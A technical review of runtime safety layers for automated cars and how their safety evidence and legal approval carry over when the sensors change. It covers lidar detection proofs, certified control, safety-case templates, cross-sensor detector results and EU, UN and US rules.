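On level ground, the algorithm always detects an upright obstacle that two beams hit. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only when the slope from the last point on the road is steep enough. Beams 0.3 degrees apart are 21 centimetres apart vertically at 40 metres, so at least two of them hit anything taller than 42 centimetres. The paper extends the calculation to sloping roads, leaning obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground and small range errors.

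The model requires three conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range must return a measurable echo from the first thing it hits. Fog, dust, glass and very dark or shiny surfaces can violate this.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for beams not to pass on either side. For the lidar in Waymo's public driving data, this means just under 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one point must lie on the road in front of the obstacle. For the same lidar, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres, so the car needs other sensors there.

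The researchers calculate a maximum speed from the distance at which detection is certain, using the same stopping formula as for limited detection range. Their simulated car brakes at 7.5 m/s² and has to detect obstacles 75 centimetres high. Its speed limit is 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), which implies a guaranteed detection range of about 21 metres, although the lidar's nominal range is 100 metres. The calculation allows 0.01 seconds for processing, but the safety layer's measured worst-case times add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit only to 17.4 m/s.

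Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. They judged that the label was too large or out of place in 153 cases, and that the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes in the other ten. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and many of the labels are not independent because they show the same vehicle in successive frames. Even with 7,565 independent successes, one could only conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate was below about 1 in 2,500.

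They also ran 2,400 simulations in which the car approached a vehicle at various speeds and distances, and deleted the vehicle from the main software's object list in a third of the runs. Below the speed limit, the safety layer did as well as a car that braked from the start.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it excludes a pedestrian who walks into the road. The detectability model covers the step that separates road from obstacle, but not the later steps that group points and remove noise. The safety layer also stops intervening once the main software has detected the obstacle, even if the car is still going to hit it. Perception Simplex might therefore not have braked in the Tempe crash, one of the four in the review, because Uber's system had detected the woman but predicted the wrong path for her.

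Weather is another limit. As a rule of thumb, the paper divides the lidar's range by 10 in haze and by 100 in dense fog, so a 100-metre lidar would have 10 metres or 1 metre left. The calculated speed limit falls accordingly, but Bansal and colleagues leave measuring visibility to other methods.

### Evidence supplied by the main software

Perception Simplex has to find obstacles itself, whereas in certified control, Jackson and colleagues leave that work to the main software and verify only the result. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to keep the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions. They argue that a monitor with its own simplified perception cannot meet all three requirements, because of problems such as the snow example described earlier.

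Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and their solution relies on this. To continue driving, the main software has to submit a certificate containing the action it proposes, sensor data that support the action, and, if necessary, an interpretation of the data. The sensor cryptographically signs its data, so the main software can select measurements but cannot invent or alter them. If the certificate fails the check, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

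For an empty lane, the certificate consists of lidar points. Each point is evidence that nothing blocked the beam before it got there. The monitor checks that the points are beyond the stopping distance and cover the width and height of the lane. It also checks that they include every lidar row that falls within the lane, and that no horizontal gap between points is too wide. The main software may leave out points that it considers snow, but leaving out too many creates too wide a gap.

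With the paper's setting, a valid certificate rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph (113 km/h). The researchers note that this rules out a car at the longer distance but not a motorcycle. The vertical gaps are a greater problem. The lidar they used has only 16 rows, spaced 2 degrees apart, so at 96 metres the rows are more than 3 metres apart and a whole car could fit between them.

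The team tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale car, using falling confetti to simulate snow. When the way ahead was clear, the monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti. The researchers then placed thin plastic cables in the car's path to represent branches and made the main software discard them as snow. The missing points left gaps, so the monitor rejected the certificate. It caught the perception error without having to recognise either snow or branches, which is the design's main strength.

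If the monitor works correctly, it guarantees that the car continues only with signed evidence that meets the stated conditions. It cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A horizontal barrier at a car park may lie between two rows of lidar beams and go undetected, and a beam that passes through glass gives false evidence of free space. The sensors, the low-level controller and the brakes must also be trusted, so a lidar that signs wrong distances can defeat the check.

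For lane keeping with a camera, the main software submits a different certificate, made up of an image and the positions of the lane markings. The monitor checks that the markings are parallel, the correct distance apart and visible in the image. It caught several errors in recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected correct positions when the markings were badly faded or hidden by other cars. A streak of sunlight on a concrete barrier could pass these checks, so the researchers added lidar points to check that the markings lie on the ground. They consider the camera certificate less trustworthy than the lidar one because it relies on a social convention rather than on physical facts about solid obstacles.

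### What a new lidar changes

A team can replace one spinning lidar with another without redoing either design from scratch. The proofs in Perception Simplex use symbols for the beam angles, mounting height, range and range error, so the team can enter new values and recalculate the smallest detectable obstacle and the maximum speed. It still has to repeat the tests on real data and check which surfaces return an echo, especially if the new laser has a different wavelength.

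The new values can make a large difference. The simulated lidar had 32 beams and a guaranteed range of about 21 metres. An example car that relied on it, with a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², would be limited to 47 km/h. The lidar in the Waymo data has 64 beams closer together, and Bansal and colleagues calculate that it detects everything taller than half a metre up to 75 metres away in clear weather. With that lidar, the same car could travel at 98 km/h using the same algorithm.

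With certified control, the team has to adjust the density check to the new lidar's rows and recalculate the size of obstacle the check rules out. The new lidar must also be able to sign its data. A denser lidar would close some of the vertical gaps.

If the team replaced the lidar with a radar or camera, they would have to design another algorithm or certificate and analyse its limits from the beginning. The slope calculation does not work on an image, and a pixel is not evidence of an unobstructed line. These designs therefore depend much more on the type of sensor than on the particular product.

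### Sensor-agnostic rules above, a lidar check below

A team can combine the two approaches by putting sensor-agnostic traffic rules above a small check built on a known sensor. Jackson and colleagues suggest including RSS criteria in certificates, for example to avoid crossing traffic at a junction. RSS would determine which space has to be clear, and the lidar points would provide evidence that it is.

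A detector like the one in Perception Simplex could also report its results in generic terms. It would report an obstacle missing from the object list as an object of unknown class at a stated distance, and enter its guaranteed range in the field for detection range. On a motorway, the example car could then follow other vehicles using its full object list, while the lidar detector checked for solid, stationary obstacles that the list had missed. If the lidar were replaced, the RSS code would stay the same, and the speed limit would change with the new guaranteed range reported through the interface.

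The lidar check mainly protects against errors in the perception software. If the main software relies on the same lidar, fog or a dirty sensor window can affect both layers, so the car still needs a channel that uses a different type of sensor. Using different types of sensors protects against the weaknesses of any one type, but the measurements above show that it does not make the detection software's errors independent.

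The team also has to decide which layer prevails when they disagree. Suppose the lidar check reports an obstacle in the lane and the main software classifies it as a paper bag. If the check prevails, the car may brake hard on a motorway for a bag. Letting the classification prevail means that a neural network that mistakes a rock for a bag can switch off the protection, which puts the whole perception system back in the trusted base. Perception Simplex leaves the decision to the main software once the obstacle is on its list, while certified control blocks the car until there is evidence of a clear path. Blocking suits the warehouse robot better than a car on a motorway, where unnecessary braking is dangerous.

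## Which safety evidence carries over to new hardware

Suppose a manufacturer has certified a sensor-agnostic safety layer for a car with lidar, radar and cameras, and now wants to use it in a cheaper model without lidar. The layer receives the same kind of object list in both cars and runs the same code, but its safety case also contains evidence about the sensors and the vehicle.

### The safety case, claim by claim

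| Claim | Evidence for the first car | For the car without lidar |
|---|---|---|
| The rules prevent collisions if their inputs are accurate enough | Mathematical proof | Stands, if the braking assumptions still hold |
| The code follows the rules | Proof, review and tests | Stands for the same compiled code on the same processor |
| The car responds in time | Measured delays | Check the layer's own delay, measure the sensors' delay again |
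| Position and speed errors stay within declared bounds | Comparison with reference measurements | Produce again |
| The car stays out of weather it cannot handle | Tests in rain, fog, snow and low sun | Produce again |
| Perception channels rarely fail together | Analysis of causes, joint tests | Produce again |
| The whole car avoids collisions | Track, road and simulator tests | Repeat every test that involves perception |

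Suppose the old sensor suite performs like sensor A in the earlier comparison, and the new one like the slower and less accurate sensor B. At 20 m/s, the safety layer should now brake for a stopped vehicle at a reading of 49.7 metres. If nobody changes the settings, it brakes only at 43.5 metres, and the car can hit the vehicle at 30 km/h even though every proof about the rules and the code still holds.

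The claim about independent channels changes the most. The first car may have taken a majority vote among lidar, radar and cameras, but the second has only two channels, so a disagreement leaves no majority. The manufacturer therefore needs a new rule for those cases, and the old calculation of joint failures no longer applies.

Removing a sensor is easier than adding one in one respect, because the first car's recordings already contain radar and camera data. Engineers can run the new perception software on that data and use the lidar data as a reference. This works only if the new car has the same radars and cameras in the same places.

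### What the standards allow

ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults in vehicle electronics, lets a company develop a component, known as a safety element out of context, before it knows which car will use it. The company writes down its assumptions about what the car will require and provide. For the safety layer, these assumptions might include a new object list every 0.1 seconds, a sensor delay below a stated limit, and brakes that can slow the car at 6 m/s².

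The company that installs the component must confirm every assumption for its own car. Under the guidance in the 2018 edition, engineers formally analyze the effects of any mismatch. Unless they can show that the difference does not matter, they must change the car's design or the component. In the example, the manufacturer could speed up the radar processing, or change the response-time setting and verify the new configuration.

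This arrangement covers the safety layer but not automatic emergency braking as a whole, because the standard requires a real vehicle for any complete vehicle function. It also depends on the developer noticing its own assumptions. If the developer tested the layer only with lidar, which locates objects precisely from side to side, it might never state how precise the sideways position had to be. The manufacturer could then confirm every listed assumption and still install a radar that wrongly places parked cars in the lane.

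ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, requires engineers to identify triggering conditions, which differ by sensor type. If the lidar is removed, its triggering conditions no longer apply. Low sun still affects the cameras and metal structures still affect the radar, but the lidar may have made those conditions harmless by detecting what the other sensors missed. Engineers therefore have to reassess every remaining condition, even though the remaining sensors are the same.

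Under UL 4600, a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, developers maintain the safety case for the product's whole life. The 2023 edition requires them to work out which claims a change affects, update the evidence, and define measurements that would reveal a false claim once the product is in use. For the car without lidar, one such measurement could be how often a stationary vehicle is already within the stopping distance when it first appears in the object list.

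None of the three standards forbids reusing safety evidence, but they don't give a method for calculating how much a worse sensor raises crash risk.

### From a hazard to a rate of missed detections

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) criticise existing safety cases for leaving a gap between claims about the vehicle, such as a crash rate, and claims about a component, such as the share of traffic lights a detector recognises. They offer a safety case template that connects the two with a chain of probabilities.

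The chain starts with an upper limit on the probability that any given frame of driving ends in a crash caused by a perception error. Engineers divide this limit among the hazards they have identified, plus a remainder for those they have missed. Each hazard pairs a driving scenario with a misperception pattern, meaning the sequences of perception errors that would make the car behave dangerously in that scenario. The share for one hazard is

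*γ* = *E* × *M* × *K*

where *E* is how often the scenario occurs, *M* is the probability of the misperception pattern in that scenario, and *K* is the probability of a crash if both occur. Engineers then split *M* by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or darkness, and calculate it for each condition from the error rate in single frames.

The worked example is a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A lidar-based neural network looks for vehicles ten times a second. The calculation goes as follows:

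1. From a model of the car's motion and from simulation, the researchers find that an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds can cause a crash. That is five frames.
2. The tracker keeps an object for nine frames after the network stops detecting it. A dangerous interruption therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.
3. In KITTI, a public dataset recorded in a German city in clear summer weather, the network missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error raises these figures to 6.7 and 11.0 per cent.
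4. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 in 55 frames is 0.00115 per cent in ordinary scenes and 0.21 per cent in crowded ones. Weighted by how common the two kinds of scene are, *M* comes to about 0.01 per cent.
5. The researchers assume one such approach every 500 metres, which makes *E* 0.22 per cent of frames, and they set *K* to 1 as the worst case.

The resulting limit is 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> crashes per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that is about one crash in 126 hours of driving. A product would need a far lower limit, but this example is an illustration with several deliberately cautious assumptions.

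Crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of the result, even though the network did slightly better in them than in ordinary scenes. This is because the estimate for crowded scenes uses only 67 frames, including three misses, so the margin for sampling error is large. More data would lower the limit without any change to the detector, but a new sensor suite starts with no crowded-scene frames.

### Which steps survive a new sensor

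Salay and colleagues designed the template to make perception components easy to replace. If a component changes but its task does not, as when a network is retrained for the same lidar, developers only need to remeasure the single-frame error rates and can calculate the higher-level figures from them. However, Salay and colleagues define a task to include its type of input, so a car that switches from lidar to cameras and radar has a new task.

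| Part of the calculation | Value with lidar | With radar and cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Stopped car ahead | Stands |
| How often it occurs | Every 500 metres | Stands on the same roads |
| Crash probability if the pattern occurs | 1 | Stands, as the worst case |
| Misses needed for a crash | 14 out of 55 frames | Recalculate for the new frame rate and tracker |
| Conditions that affect perception | Crowded or ordinary scenes | Choose again |
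| Independence of misses | Assumed | Justify again |
| Misses per frame | 6.7% and 11.0% | Measure again |

The scenarios and their frequency depend on the roads, but the table's other entries depend to some degree on the sensors. Small changes in those sensor-dependent entries can have disproportionately large effects on risk. If the miss rate in ordinary scenes doubled from 6.7 to 13.4 per cent, the probability of at least 14 misses would rise about a thousandfold, from 0.00115 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

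A faster sensor can also increase the risk. If the tracker still drops an object after nine misses, it does so in half the time at 20 frames a second. A dangerous interruption then takes 19 misses out of 110 frames. With the same miss rate per frame, this is about 11 times as likely as 14 misses out of 55 frames at 10 frames a second. The manufacturer would have to change the tracker's setting along with the sensor.

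The weakest assumption is that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a network that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably keep missing it. If only one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind that the network never detects, *M* would be about ten times the calculated value. The cars that are missed repeatedly will differ between sensors, since a very dark car is harder for a lidar to detect and a car with an unfamiliar shape may be harder for a camera network.

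The remainder allowed for missed hazards should also be reassessed when the hardware changes. The paper suggests using a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6 per cent. But the catalogue describes crashes by human drivers, so it may omit hazards caused by sensors. Radar, for example, can cause braking for an overhead gantry that no driver would mistake for an obstacle.

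*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies the template to a camera-based detector. It reuses the stopped-car scenario, its frequency and the worst-case crash probability, but the error rates and conditions are new. A clustering algorithm sorted driving images into ten groups by weather, place, time of day and image quality. The detector was unreliable in two groups, including one of clear nights on city streets with poor image quality, so the paper excludes both from the operational design domain.

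Their limit was 5.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per frame, over 2,000 times the lidar figure. This does not show that cameras are 2,000 times worse, because the images came from a different dataset that included night and snow, and Salvi and colleagues used the single-frame miss rate of 23 per cent instead of calculating the probability of 14 misses. That substitution is not cautious, since if misses were independent, a car would miss at least 14 of 55 frames about 40 per cent of the time.

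### How well perception transfers between sensors

Experiments on perception networks give some idea of how much the error rates can change. The usual score is average precision, which combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Its mean over all object classes is called mAP, and both run from 0 to 100. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

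| Change | Score with suitable training or all sensors | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lidars arranged for a bus instead of a taxi | 62.0 | 53.1 |
| Cameras 50 cm lower, StreamPETR detector | 52.7 | 17.3 |
| Cameras 50 cm lower, BEVFormer-S detector | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| Lidar removed, radar and camera left | 79.3 | 52.7 |
| Camera removed, lidar and radar left | 79.3 | 77.3 |

The lidar result in the first row comes from real vehicles. In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) trained a detector on a robotaxi with one main lidar on the roof and tested it on a robobus with lidars around its body. Both vehicles drove in Japan, and the labels followed the same rules. The detector's score fell much more for some object types than for others. Without retraining, it scored 36.4 on buses and 65.0 on pedestrians. Further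 training on a tenth of the robobus data raised the bus score to 70.9.

That further training raised the overall score to 61.8, almost as high as training on the robobus data alone. It used no more than about 1,300 labelled frames, so adapting a detector can require little labelled data. Training on labels generated by a larger model, however, left the score at about 52. The best model reached 65.6 overall, but its pedestrian score of 62.6 was slightly below the original taxi detector's, a decline that the overall average does not show.

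Moving cameras by half a metre can do more harm to object detection. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) simulated the same drives with cameras placed for an SUV and for a small car. The number of cameras and their lenses stayed the same. Across six detectors, the change of position lowered mAP by 19.6 points on average. For detectors moved from the SUV to the small car, the average position error of the vehicles and people they detected grew by 0.34 metres.

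Accuracy on the original car poorly predicted accuracy on a different one. StreamPETR's score fell from 57.5 on the SUV to 17.3 on the small car, while BEVFormer-S's fell from 59.5 to 48.8. Embacher and colleagues attribute the difference to how the detectors represent space. BEVFormer-S collects image information for fixed points on a grid around the car, while StreamPETR's representation of each object adapts more closely to the camera positions in its training data. Converting the SUV images to the small car's viewpoint and training on the converted images recovered more than half of the average drop in score.

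*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test to 14 camera arrangements in identical simulated scenes. Three of the four detectors almost stopped working when the field of view changed. The paper also introduces a measure of how much two arrangements differ, based on the number of cameras and their positions, directions and fields of view. The measure ranked unfamiliar arrangements by difficulty fairly well for those three detectors (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80), but not for the fourth (0.10).

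A manufacturer could use such a measure to decide which cars to test first, but not to replace the tests, because Bader and colleagues found predictions of the actual scores unstable. Their detectors were also weak, averaging at most 16 mAP even on familiar arrangements. A detector trained on six arrangements at once still lost between 38 and 71 per cent of its score on three new ones.

The beam count on a lidar's data sheet can be a poor guide to its performance. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, compared roadside lidars with 16, 32, 80 and 128 beams as the same kinds of cars and bicycles passed. The 80-beam and 128-beam models performed about equally well because their downward beams had nearly the same layout. If the 80 beams had been evenly spaced, only about a third as many would have hit the target. Mounting height also changed the ranking of the sensors at close range.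 The numbers apply to roadside lidars, but a car's lidar depends on the same geometry, so "at least 64 beams" would be a poor assumption in a safety case.

Comparisons between public datasets are harder to interpret. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports a severe performance loss when a lidar detector trained on one dataset ran on another, and attributes it to the different lidars, but such datasets usually differ in their roads and labels too. Methods meant to reduce dependence on the sensor have had mixed results. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), the proposed training made transfer slightly worse whenever one particular dataset was involved.

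### Taking the lidar away

In the experiment closest to the example, Paek and Kong (2025, *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*) trained a single network on every combination of camera, lidar and radar data so that it could cope with a missing sensor. When they ran it without the lidar, average precision fell from 79.3 to 52.7 for saloon cars and from 60.4 to 36.2 for buses and trucks.

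The loss was largest where a manufacturer might not expect it:

| Weather | All three sensors | Without lidar | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78.8 | 49.1 | 29.7 |
| Sleet | 74.2 | 46.0 | 28.2 |
| Heavy snow | 65.8 | 57.2 | 8.6 |

Removing the lidar reduced performance less in snow than in clear weather because snow had already weakened the lidar. The old weather limits are therefore of little use in judging the new car. Its performance may be less sensitive to snow than the old car's and still be too poor on a clear day.

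The result probably overstates the loss for a well-designed car without lidar. Paek and Kong describe their camera network as a limitation. It scored only 14.8 by itself, and a stronger one would contribute more. But the network learned to judge distance with the help of lidar data during training, so a manufacturer that sells cars without lidar may still need some development vehicles that have it.

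*MambaFusion* (2026) reports a similar figure for a different network, which kept 67.3 per cent of its mAP without lidar and 85.2 per cent without cameras. The paper concludes that the system preserves "essential safety margins", but this does not follow, because mAP counts a missed car at 10 metres the same as one at 70 metres and does not show whether 14 misses happened during one approach. These experiments are good evidence that old error rates do not carry over to new hardware, but they do not establish what the new rates are.

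### A precedent from aviation

Aviation has already separated sensors from safety rules in a certified system. TCAS II, the established collision-avoidance system on airliners, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and calculates their distance from the reply delay. If two aircraft come too close, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. Experts wrote its rules by hand, with thresholds suited to those measurements. Later versions can also track other aircraft by the positions they broadcast, which reduces the number of queries, but they return to direct queries when an aircraft becomes a possible threat.

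The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored ACAS X as the successor. One module uses measurements to estimate the position and speed of each nearby aircraft. It outputs a set of possible states, each with a weight, to represent the uncertainty. A second module, the threat logic, uses precomputed tables to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty across those states. Developers can add a source of measurements by extending the first module, as long as its output keeps the same form and is accurate enough.

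The ACAS X family can use data from different sensors. ACAS Xa, for large aircraft, combines replies to its transponder queries with the positions other aircraft broadcast, and checks one against the other. ACAS Xu, for larger drones, can also use radar to detect aircraft that have no transponder.

New sources still need approval. RTCA, the US organisation that develops standards for aviation equipment, published separate performance standards for ACAS Xa in 2018 and ACAS Xu in 2020. Airborne radar for detecting traffic has its own standard, and regulators must approve its installation on the aircraft. ACAS Xu can also advise turns and needs tables for them, so the threat logic is not identical across the family.

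An aviation radar supplier can test its product against published accuracy requirements before anyone connects it to the threat logic. For cars, ISO 23150 standardises the format of the object list but sets no minimum accuracy for the values in it, so each developer of a safety layer has to write its own requirements. The task is also harder on the road, where few of the things a car must avoid carry a transponder.

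### Certify once, deploy on any hardware?

Safety evidence does not always carry over to new hardware. The example car can run certified code, receive a correctly formatted object list and still brake too late. Some hardware cannot meet the assumptions behind the evidence.

Engineers can reasonably certify the safety layer's rules and code once, against written assumptions, and then approve each sensor suite by showing that it meets those assumptions wherever the car will drive. Each car model also needs its own integration tests.

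How much work this saves depends on the change. If a manufacturer only retrains the perception network, it can run the new version on its existing test recordings and recalculate the limits. If it moves a camera or buys a different radar, some of those recordings no longer match the car, and the manufacturer has to collect new ones or show that converted data are good enough. If it removes the lidar, it also has to redo the analysis of triggering conditions and joint failures. The proofs of the rules, which are not the most expensive part of the safety case, carry over in all three cases.

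## How road and machinery rules treat the choice of sensor

The manufacturer that removes the lidar from its cheaper model needs legal approval as well as new evidence. A regulator can set requirements for the car's behaviour and let the manufacturer choose the sensors, or it can specify which sensors the car must carry. Road rules mostly take the first approach. Machinery rules developed around certified sensors, because a factory often buys a safety sensor separately and connects it to a machine that another company built.

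### What the EU requires of a driverless vehicle

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for type approval, in which an authority approves a design before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation covers driverless vehicles that operate in a defined area, drive a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. Its main collision requirements for town and country roads describe results:

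| Situation | Required result |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | No collision |
| A pedestrian in plain view crosses at up to 5 km/h | No collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A cyclist in plain view crosses at up to 15 km/h | No collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction | Impact speed reduced by at least 20 km/h |

These requirements limit the choice of sensor without specifying one. With the same response time and braking as before, the example car needs 31.5 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so its sensors must detect a pedestrian at least that far ahead.

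The rule for vehicles that cut in also limits the delay. It uses the time to collision, which is the time until impact if nobody changes speed. The driverless vehicle must avoid a crash if, when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into its lane, the time to collision is above

*t* = *v* / 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* / 2

where *v* is the difference in speed, *β* the braking, *ρ* the time needed to start braking and *τ* the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles, the regulation sets these last three at 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or 27 metres.

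The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so that a tracker has time to confirm it as an object. The system then has 0.1 seconds, about one radar frame, to respond to the lane change. If it took 0.3 seconds to respond and braked at 6 m/s², it would hit the other vehicle at a relative speed of 23 km/h.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer defines the vehicle's operational design domain, including the weather it can drive in. The manufacturer can exclude conditions in which a sensor works poorly, but only if the vehicle can detect them. For example, a company could seek approval for a camera-only shuttle that never drives in fog. The shuttle would still have to recognise fog, rain, snow and changes in light, and stop safely when conditions left its domain.

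### Evidence beyond the tests

Driving tests cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough. The regulation suggests 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation as one possible target. By the rule of thumb used earlier for error-free trials, demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years.

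The manufacturer must therefore also submit a safety concept, which explains how the design keeps risk acceptable both when components fail and when they work as built. The safety concept must cover missed and false detections and be backed by hazard analyses and test results. Possible measures include redundancy and using different systems for the same function, but the regulation requires neither.

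The authority checks the documents selectively and tests the vehicle on a track and in real traffic. It also simulates faults by feeding false output signals into the system. This method suits a sensor-agnostic safety layer because engineers can insert errors at the interface, as Nascimento and colleagues did. Engineers still have to find out how often real sensors cause those errors.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's scenario tests evaluate how the whole system behaves rather than how its components work. He also argues that on-road testing and monitoring after sale blur the boundary between testing and deployment, making the public subjects of a continuing experiment. His first point is accurate for the driving tests, but the required paperwork covers components in much more detail. Manufacturers must list every sensed variable and its working range,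 explain how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour, and even describe the surface finish of the materials around each sensor.

### Changing a sensor after approval

Under the regulation, a manufacturer that changes a component of the sensing system or how it is installed must notify the authority, and the change is "subject to further assessment". This applies even if the safety layer's code and input format stay the same.

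For the car without lidar, the manufacturer would have to explain how radar and cameras now meet the same behavioural requirements. The change might also create a new vehicle type, because the regulation treats vehicles as different types if they differ in essential features of the driving system's design. Moving a camera would also require notification, though the assessment could be much smaller. Because the rule does not set fixed tests for each kind of change, the authority can accept old evidence, but the manufacturer cannot know in advance how much.

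Manufacturers' obligations continue after approval. They need procedures for dealing with wear, "especially for sensors", and must report safety-relevant events from vehicles in use. They also need a certificate, valid for at most three years, for their safety management system (the company's processes for finding and correcting safety problems).

The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), made it possible to produce self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. Self-parking cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in their path. Their tests include obstacles behind curves and at both ends of ramps, where a sensor's field of view can matter more than its range.

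The amended rules let a self-parking system use perception sensors installed in the car park. A sensor-agnostic safety layer could take an object list from ceiling cameras as easily as from sensors on the car, although the manufacturer would remain responsible for the result. The manufacturer also specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. If the manufacturer chose a test object one metre tall, passing the test would not show that the car stops for a crawling child. The authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios, so it has to check that the manufacturer's choice is reasonable.

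### The UN regulation

A similar approach will probably soon apply in many more countries. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying agreement on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. These countries recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer may not need to repeat the full approval process in each one.

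Regulation No. 185 relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must also show that their test methods, including simulators, are credible, UN News (2026) reports. This matters for a new sensor suite because a simulator validated with lidar may not reproduce a radar's false echoes. UN vehicle regulations also usually require manufacturers to report changes to an approved type to the approval authority, which then decides whether the approval still applies.

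A companion document, the Global Technical Regulation, is meant for a wider group of countries, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the regulation's main method as a safety case instead of a single performance figure. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, asked for public comments on the draft. AAMVA (2026), which represents North American vehicle licensing officials, supported the draft's preference for performance requirements over prescriptive ones.

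China has gone further by making its own standard mandatory. GlobalAutoRegs reports that GB 44721:2026 covers self-driving vehicles, with or without a person ready to take over. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the national rules were based on the global draft but would be more detailed.

The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology. That is a fair description of any regime built on safety cases, because the quality of an approval depends on whether the authority can recognise a weak argument about an unfamiliar sensor.

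### A braking test that names no sensor

The US rule for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, relies much more on fixed tests. NHTSA adopted it in 2024 for cars and light trucks. Under the rule, a vehicle must avoid hitting another vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The system must also brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), but it need not prevent every crash at those higher speeds.

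The pedestrian tests take place in daylight and darkness, at speeds up to about 40 mph (65 km/h) depending on the scenario. A manufacturer can use any sensors to pass them, but the scenarios reflect known sensor weaknesses. Darkness makes pedestrians hard to detect with an ordinary camera. Another test checks that the car does not brake hard for a steel plate lying on the road, which can return a strong radar echo.

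The 2024 rule set September 2029 as the deadline for most manufacturers. The main US car makers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

In the US, the manufacturer of the car without lidar would not need NHTSA's approval before selling it. The manufacturer would have to make sure that the car still met the standard, and could face a recall if it did not. Changing a sensor is therefore simpler than in the EU, but a regulator may not examine the new design until something has gone wrong.

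The tests cover only a small part of the conditions a car will encounter. They take place in clear, dry weather, so a car could pass every one and still fail to detect a pedestrian in fog. A future sensor may also have a weakness that the current scenarios don't reveal, just as tests designed only for cameras might not have revealed radar's weaknesses.

### A law that counts sensor types

A New Jersey Legislature bill, *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), would create a three-year pilot programme for fully autonomous vehicles. Each vehicle would need a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail. The vehicle would also have to be able to avoid obstacles while coming to a safe stop after such a failure.

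New Jersey's Senate Transportation Committee adopted this text on 11 May 2026, but it was still a bill in July, when The Next Web published *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors*. ArenaEV's *New Jersey proposed autonomous law could exclude Tesla camera-only tech* mentions a similar bill in New York. A federal law could change what states can require. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the SELF DRIVE Act, a January 2026 draft that would have major effects on state and local rules.

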